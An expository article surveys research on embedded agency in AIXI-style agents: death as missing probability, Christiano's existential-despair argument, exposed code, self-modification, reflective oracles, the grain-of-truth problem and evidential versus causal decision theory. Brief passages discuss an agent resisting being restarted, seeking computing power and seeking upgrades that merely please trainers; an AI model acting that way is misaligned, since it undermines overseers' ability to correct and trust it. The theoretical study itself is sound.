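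According to Wyeth, Hutter has always held that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself, because people believed for centuries that their souls were separate from their bodies and mostly came to no harm. Others reply that pain protected those people whatever they believed, and that people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly. The human case is therefore a better argument for giving the agent something like pain than for leaving AIXI unchanged.

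### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mixture contains programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. If no percept arrives, the agent can never act again, because a policy needs a history that ends in a percept. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. They prove that an agent that maximises return behaves exactly as if death led to a state that gives zero reward forever, so AIXI assigns death a value of zero even though its definition doesn't specify that value.

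Death has a return of 0, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than death. An agent that knows its environment then avoids certain death whenever it can still get any reward. Negative rewards reverse this. With three steps left and a reward of −0.5 at each, living has a return of −1.5, so the agent takes the first chance to die. In most models of learning from reward, adding a constant to every reward does not change the agent's behavior, because every policy receives the constant equally often. Here only a living agent receives it, so adding 1 to every reward makes the agent avoid death again.

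Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it could, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence, and its designers would not have to specify a danger level that it could then evade. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is hard. The agent would also have a reason to stop anyone from restarting it.

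When AIXI survives a danger, it becomes more confident that there was no danger. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a lever: that each pull kills it with probability 1/10, and that the lever is harmless. Each pull it survives multiplies the odds on the deadly hypothesis by 0.9, so that hypothesis has a weight of about 26 percent after ten pulls and 0.5 percent after 50. If the deadly hypothesis were true and 1,000 such agents each pulled the lever 50 times, about five would survive, and each survivor would be more than 99 percent sure that the lever was harmless.

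The survivors have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and a bystander who saw one agent survive 50 pulls would update by the same amount. But the bystander could also have seen the agent die, which the agent itself could never observe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes goes to zero, whether or not that path is dangerous. Its beliefs about other paths may not change. If one action is always safe and another leads off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that the cliff is safe.

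These results refute the claim that AIXI can't represent death at all, but they don't show that it would expect to die when an anvil falls. A program may stop writing output for reasons unrelated to death, such as being stuck in a loop. In their paper on utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. Their alternative treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst. If −0.5 is the lowest possible reward, that probability counts as −0.5 at each of the three steps, and the agent has no reason to prefer death.

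### Learning from corrupted actions

Wyeth has proposed changing how AIXI handles histories that its own choices would not have produced, which might let it learn to protect its hardware. Suppose a magnet near the computer makes the robot pull the risky lever when AIXI would have pulled the safe one. If AIXI follows the obvious rule, which is to accept the history as it stands and plan the best course from there, it learns nothing about the magnet. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a game and then taking over the controller, because you learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves.

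Wyeth's version ignores the record of its past actions. It works out what AIXI would have chosen at each step from the percepts alone, and treats those choices as its actions. If it would have chosen the safe lever but the camera shows the arm on the risky one, something in the world must have interfered, and a program that includes the magnet's effect can explain the mismatch. After engineers have tried several harmless disturbances, the shortest programs that fit the results should describe how the computer's physics affects the arm. Such programs would also predict that if the computer were crushed, the arm would never again carry out the agent's choices. The agent would then avoid the anvil without representing the computer as the source of its choices.

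Wyeth proved part of this. If something alters the agent's actions by a computable rule, the agent receives any given percepts with the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI whose environment includes that rule. The step from magnets to anvils is an informal argument, which assumes that the agent can see its own actions and that engineers run their safe experiments before giving it control of anything powerful.

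It also requires a very close approximation of AIXI, because a real machine sometimes chooses badly without any interference. Given more time, the machine might work out a better choice for an earlier step and conclude that something had corrupted its original choice. It might then learn that corruption is less common on faster computers, and start to seek computing power. Wyeth has not managed to prove whether this would happen.

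### Existential despair

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano argued that a physical approximation of AIXI would learn physics, come to doubt that its actions affect anything, and start behaving erratically.

Suppose the agent's computer sits in an indestructible box, with one input wire and one output wire, in a universe with simple laws and a simple starting state. In the *physics model*, everything follows physical law, including the computer, and the program ignores the actions it reads. The *control model* is the same except that those actions determine the signal on the output wire. Both models predict the agent's percepts perfectly, because the computer actually produces those actions. But the control model also has to specify the output wire, which Christiano optimistically estimates would take 10,000 bits, so the physics model gets about 2^10,000 times as much weight.

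The physics model predicts the same rewards for every action, so it doesn't influence the agent's choice. The control model could still guide the agent sensibly if there were no other competing models. Christiano's third model adds a password to the physics model, so that the agent receives a large reward if it ever outputs a particular string of 19 bits. If the password takes 100 bits to specify, this model outweighs the control model by a factor of 2^9,900. The agent would try the password, find that nothing happened, and move on to the next one.

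For every program that rewards a password, another punishes it, and the two might cancel out. But they would have to cancel almost perfectly, because a remainder of even one part in 2^9,000 of the passwords' weight would outweigh the control model.

In a comment on *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Wyeth replied that AIXI's programs receive the actions as free inputs, so they don't need to explain them. This is a good reply if the agent models only its surroundings. The physics model would then need a description of the computer and its software, which could take far more than 10,000 bits, while the control model could just read the actions. But in Christiano's simplified universe, the computer follows from the laws and the starting state without extra bits, and specifying the wire still takes 10,000 bits, so Wyeth's reply doesn't settle that case. Wyeth added that any possibility that the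 environment computes the actions should cancel out of the agent's calculation, but this is true only of models in which no action makes a difference.

Christiano also considered how an approximate agent might escape despair. It can easily check that its actions match the signals on the output wire, but to check the physics model it would have to simulate itself. If the physics model lost one bit of weight for each signal the agent couldn't check, the two models would have equal weight after 10,000 signals. Christiano thought it fragile to rely on an agent failing to realise something, especially if it could observe its own hardware.

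### When others can read the code

A physical agent affects the world through more than its official outputs. For example, it gives off heat, and other agents may be able to inspect its program. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with a game in *Failures of an embodied AIXI*. A robot carrying cargo worth $1 meets Omega, which carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first part of the robot's program shows plainly that the robot is about to drop its cargo and then wait.

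A short program written for the game wins the $100, but AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI, never does if the robot's computer runs it in the ordinary way, however many rounds it plays. AIXItl controls what the robot does next but can't rewrite the program that makes the decision, and Omega looks only at that program.

In Soares's second game, the robot and Omega get 2 points each if both cooperate. The robot can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but only after a long calculation that warms its computer. If Omega defects, both get 1. A cautious Omega defects whenever the robot heats up, so a robot that can stop itself from calculating gets 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every move, whichever move it chooses, so it heats up, Omega defects, and it gets 1.

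One commenter proposed letting AIXItl output a whole program. The robot would store a backup of AIXItl, run the new program, and then restore the backup. This would let AIXItl rewrite the code that Omega inspects, but AIXItl would not know about the backup and so would have no reason to protect it. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* also considers connecting AIXItl's output directly to its own code. The resulting program might win the game, but it would no longer be AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it.

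Wyeth thinks such situations almost never occur. A person would usually fail too if a doctor demanded a particular brain scan before treating them, and Wyeth suggests that an agent that could choose which calculations to run could do about as well as a person. But programs are much easier to inspect than brains, because whoever runs a program can copy and read it. Exposed code is therefore likely to matter more for artificial agents than for people.

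### Self-modification

AIXI has no use for a better computer, because its definition already gives it unlimited computation. An approximation could benefit from one, but may not recognize the benefit if it plans as AIXI does. Suppose a machine in world G makes mistakes and pulls the better lever only 80 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.9. An upgrade would take one unrewarded step and end the mistakes. Over 20 steps, the machine would earn 18 without the upgrade and 19 with it. But it plans as if all its later choices will be the best available, so it expects to earn 20 without the upgrade and declines it.

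Trainers could reward the machine for upgrading itself, but Rob B points out that it would then look for upgrades that please the trainers. He concludes that agents of this kind would not set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one easier. However, the agent could still design a more capable machine if it expected that to bring reward, because other machines are an ordinary part of its environment.

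### Space-time embedded intelligence

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the boundary in stages.

| Agent | What computes its choices | What can change its program |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | A machine outside the world | Nothing |
| Self-modifying agent | An outside machine with limited time and memory | The agent |
| Space-embedded agent | An outside machine | The agent and the world |
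| Space-time-embedded agent | The world | The world, including the agent |

The self-modifying agent outputs an action and the program it will use at the next step. The space-embedded agent only proposes its next program, and the world determines what that program will be. This agent can die, and it can predict that people will give it new sensors or better code. But no agent of this kind can match every other agent in all worlds, because for any program there is a world that gives it a reward of 0 forever and gives every other program 1.

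In the last stage, the world also runs the agent's program. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t, ρ the probabilities of what comes next, u a utility function and γₜ the weight of step t. The value of a history is then

V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) · [ γₜ₊₁ · u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁) ],

where the sum runs over all possible contents πₜ₊₁. The best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most a given length, with the highest value. AIXI's equation takes a maximum at every step, but this one takes a maximum only once, over initial programs. After that the world runs its course. As Orseau and Ring put it, the only genuine choice belongs to whoever writes the first program, and the programmers are part of the world too.

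They illustrate this with a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. The agent may need to detect and avoid those patterns.

This framework covers mortality, limited computation and improvements to the agent's own hardware. It needs no special theory of how an agent should reason about itself, because it evaluates each initial program by what would happen if that program ran. However, it lacks clearly defined actions and, after the first step, a fixed boundary between the agent and everything else. Nobody knows the right ρ for the actual universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they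 doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

The best program may also be very simple. For the agent that would lose three of its ten pulls by working out a plan, the best initial program tries the risky lever once and then keeps whichever lever gives more reward, without calculating anything. This program is not a consequentialist agent because it does not compare outcomes itself, although whoever chose it by Orseau and Ring's equation had to do so.

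## Predicting oneself and other agents of equal power

An agent that is part of its world may share it with others that reason as well as it does, and it has to predict them to act well. AIXI can't reliably predict a copy of itself. It considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and its own choices are harder to compute than that. Its hypotheses therefore don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI.

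The bound on AIXI's prediction errors depends on the prior weight of the true environment, and an environment outside AIXI's hypothesis class has none. AIXI might still predict its copy well, for instance if the copy keeps repeating one action, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that the convergence theorem no longer applies.

More computing power would not solve the problem. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the pennies match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine both players as deterministic programs with unlimited time that know each other's code. If the second player can predict that the first will show heads, it shows tails. But if the first can predict that, it shows tails too, which contradicts the prediction. If each player runs the other's program,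 both run forever, because every simulation contains another. A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs doesn't help either, since it can't in general predict programs that use the device.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists met this difficulty in another form. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using.

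Small classes of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some chosen step, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever weights a player puts on these strategies, the best reply is also in the class.

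If tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the class no longer always contains a player's best reply. After a defection, it may now be worth cooperating again in case the opponent forgives, and no strategy in the original class does that. Adding this new best reply to the class changes the other player's beliefs, and so that player's best reply, which may again lie outside the class. Including every possible strategy doesn't work either, because there are too many for a prior to give each one a positive weight.

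### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided the loop with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If they are equal, it may give either answer or choose at random.

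The random answers prevent contradictions. Without them, a program could query whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then make either answer false by outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no.

| How often the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | Always no | No |
| 80 percent of the time | 0.2 | Always no | No |
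| Half the time | 0.5 | Any | Yes |
| Never | 1 | Always yes | No |

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle is consistent for all such questions at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let V₁ and V₀ be their expected values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₀ + 1)/2, asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes the first action if the answer is yes. In the two-lever world with three pulls left and a weight of 1/3 on G, the risky lever is worth 5/9 per pull and the safe one 1/2. The program outputs 1 with probability 19/36, so the oracle answers yes and the agent pulls the risky lever. With two pulls left, the levers tie and the probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may give either answer, whereas an ordinary approximation could switch between the two forever.

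In matching pennies, each player's question to the oracle depends on the answer the other player receives. Suppose the second player shows heads with probability q. The first player then wins with probability q by showing heads and 1 − q by showing tails, so the first player's program outputs 1 with probability q. If q is above 1/2, the first player must show heads for certain, but then the second must show tails, which makes q zero. A q below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. Under the only consistent oracle, both players show heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

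Fallenstein and colleagues proved in general that agents that choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. Game theory usually starts from a list of players, but here the other players are an ordinary part of the world.

### An AIXI on the same level as its world

Leike and colleagues used the oracle to build a version of AIXI that can be among its own hypotheses. Its environments are programs that may consult the oracle. Some of these programs get stuck, and the oracle's answers fill in the missing probability so that the total is always 1. The mixture of all these environments is itself one of them, much as AIXI's mixture is on AIXI's own list. Unlike AIXI's programs, a program with the oracle can also compute the best policy for any environment in the class, using the comparison described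 above. An environment that contains such agents therefore belongs to the class, and each agent gives that environment some weight.

This *reflective AIXI* also avoids one premise of the anvil argument, because its hypotheses can include the computation that chooses its actions. But it still treats those actions as free inputs when it plans.

The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found an algorithm that shows a reflective oracle can be limit computable. It lists all possible questions and guesses answers to the first k of them, each to a precision of 2^(−k). It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check for contradictions. If the guesses pass, it extends them to the next question with twice the precision. If no extension passes, it goes back and revises an earlier guess. Because each stage has only finitely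 many possible guesses, every answer eventually settles, although nobody can tell when.

Reflective AIXI is therefore limit computable too, whereas exact AIXI may belong to a higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. In their view, its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

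A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents don't know what game they are in. Suppose one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third, though either could win every round by changing strategy. Leike and colleagues show that dogmatic priors can keep both players in this pattern forever, because each expects any change to end all reward. Thompson samplers do better, because in every computable game the probability that each sampler's policy is within any given margin of the best reply approaches 1 over time.

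### The 2025 extension

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original question in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The 2016 paper included the claim that reflective oracles meet the conditions of the 1993 theorem, but without a full proof. The new paper constructs the class of strategies explicitly and proves that Bayesian players of a known repeated game come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. The players need no added exploration and need not know that the others are Bayesian. The paper also extends reflective oracles from two symbols to any finite number, with separate types for actions and percepts.

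Several earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding a small random real number to each reward in a game like matching pennies prevents convergence. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same value, and the random numbers make an exact tie almost impossible. Players who don't randomise either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to win. The new result avoids this problem because its games are computable, so they can't contain arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

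That influence is also the weak point, because all the players have to consult the same oracle. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria, and the oracle determines which one they reach. If the drivers used different oracles, one could keep left and the other right, each acting correctly on a false prediction. Requiring a shared oracle therefore treats part of the coordination problem as already solved. Wyeth and co-authors accept that the assumption is hard to justify for people in general, and suggest more tentatively that it might suit members of one culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is much easier to defend for an agent that only has to predict itself.

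### Joint AIXI

Another, more direct change to AIXI is to stop treating its actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter's *joint AIXI* applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if the agent's actions were more data. It plans by using the predictor to forecast the percepts after each possible action. Researchers had generally assumed that this obvious idea fails, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

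Joint AIXI can go wrong even in a world where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and each percept copies the action. A short program describes this world, so AIXI makes few mistakes in it. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must predict actions as well as percepts, so it has to combine "percepts copy actions" with some guess about the actions, such as a fair coin. This combination gives any particular sequence of t actions a probability of only 2^(−t). The lower limit that dominance sets on the history's probability therefore halves at each step, and the argument that caps AIXI's mistakes no longer works.

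Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. Infinitely often, the probability it assigns to the correct percept is below 1 by at least a fixed margin. No program can generate this sequence, because if one could, the whole history would be computable and Solomonoff's predictor would learn it.

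The second theorem shows that if the predictor is normalised so that its probabilities add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment on AIXI's list, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts keep coming. Its probability for the correct next percept goes to 1. Normalisation only redistributes missing probability, so the original predictor must fail in the copying world because it keeps assigning probability to no further percept arriving, not because it predicts the wrong symbol.

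Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. In the first, an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI's own policy may never produce the harmful sequence. The second covers the agent's own actions, but only for the normalised version in deterministic worlds, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random ones. It also doesn't cover what would follow actions the agent never takes. The usual convergence theorem doesn't settle the question either, because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it still lacks a grain of truth.

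### The action as evidence

Joint AIXI also differs from AIXI in treating its own choice as evidence about which world it is in. Suppose it has one pull left and two hypotheses. The first, with weight 1/3, is that it is in world G and pulls the risky lever 90 percent of the time. The second, with weight 2/3, is that it is in world H and pulls that lever 30 percent of the time. To evaluate a risky pull, joint AIXI first updates on the pull itself. The weights become proportional to 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 and 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, so the probability of G rises to 0.6. The risky lever's expected reward is then 0.6, and joint AIXI prefers it to the safe lever's 0.5. AIXI doesn't update its weights on an action before seeing the percept, so it values the risky lever at 1/3 and pulls the safe one.

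Philosophers call these two ways of choosing *evidential* and *causal decision theory*. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, express the difference with a hidden state s that the action a does not cause:

evidential: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

Under both theories, the agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The theories differ only in whether the action should change the agent's belief about s.

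The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in an opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoff under evidential decision theory is $990,000 for the opaque box alone and $11,000 for both. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and taking both always brings $1,000 more.

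Supporters of the causal view hold that an action under one's control shouldn't change one's beliefs about things it can't affect. Supporters of the evidential view answer that if an action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, it carries information about them, even if it doesn't affect them. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31 percent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21 percent favoured taking one.

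The problem is more realistic than it sounds. With these amounts, the evidential theory recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Employers and parents often predict behaviour more accurately than that, and someone who can read a program's code may predict its behaviour far more accurately.

Another case counts against the evidential view. A parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. Someone who would enjoy petting a kitten is deciding whether to do it. Petting the kitten is evidence of infection, so under the evidential theory it may be better not to, even though holding back would not cure an infection. Under the causal theory the person should pet the kitten, which seems right.

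AIXI could take either one box or both in Newcomb's problem, even though its rule is causal in that an action never changes the weights of its programs by itself. The programs read the action before they write the percept, so a short program could pay $1 million whenever the agent takes one box and $1,000 whenever it takes both, without representing when anyone filled the boxes. After enough rounds in which both choices occurred, AIXI could give this program most of the weight and take one box. It takes both if the programs with the most weight set the boxes' contents without reading the action.

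Evidential decision theory also has more than one natural extension to a series of decisions, whereas causal decision theory has only one. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an evidential agent that updates only on its next action from one that updates on its whole future policy. Joint AIXI is the first kind. Wyeth and Hutter call this arguably short-sighted, because the agent plans ahead but ignores what its intended later decisions might reveal.

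### Agents that predict whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues build a theory of multi-agent learning on the evidential approach. Their agents consider hypotheses about *universes*, which assign probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. A universe can contain other agents that predict this agent. An *embedded Bayesian agent* updates its weights on these hypotheses after each action and again after each percept. In the basic version, it then looks for the policy with the highest expected return, given what its weighted mixture of universes predicts after each action.

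This changes, for example, how an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent, with probability p of cooperating, expects 2p from cooperating and 1 + 2p from defecting, so it defects. An embedded agent that knows about the copy expects both to make the same choice. It therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

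The agent can cooperate without being certain that the other player is a copy. Suppose it believes with probability s that the other player is a copy, and otherwise expects that player to choose by an independent coin toss. If the agent's own choice is not evidence about which case holds, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1 + s and defecting 2 − s, so it cooperates if s is above 1/2.

This reasoning depends on beliefs that link the agent's policy to its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues prove that without such links, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one. They also prove that a universal prior always contains these links, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. If one agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a second, unrelated agent might take another 1,000, while a copy of the first might take 20. Linked beliefs never predict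 worse than their unlinked counterparts on average across universes, weighted by the agent's own prior, but they can predict worse in a universe where the agents are less alike than the prior implies.

If the mixture has a grain of truth about the universe, including the agent itself, its predictions of actions and percepts converge to the true ones. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can meet this condition. They also prove that an alternative exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor. They call the framework, which starts from a universal prior over universes, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence.

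In repeated games, such agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent plays its best policy given its own beliefs, and those beliefs closely match what happens. Twins can cooperate in this equilibrium, which they cannot do in any Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, but agents whose beliefs contain no links still defect.

Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory because it gives agents new ways to cooperate and because it matches current AI models that predict actions and observations together. Those models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. These are reasons to study such agents, but they don't resolve the parasite case.

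The framework requires every action to have a nonzero probability, which keeps the calculation defined but doesn't make it accurate. An agent that learns about itself from a long history of defecting could end up like Demski and Garrabrant's agent that never turns right. If it thinks it would cooperate only because of a fault in its own machine and not its twin's, it will expect to be exploited if it cooperates, and so go on defecting.
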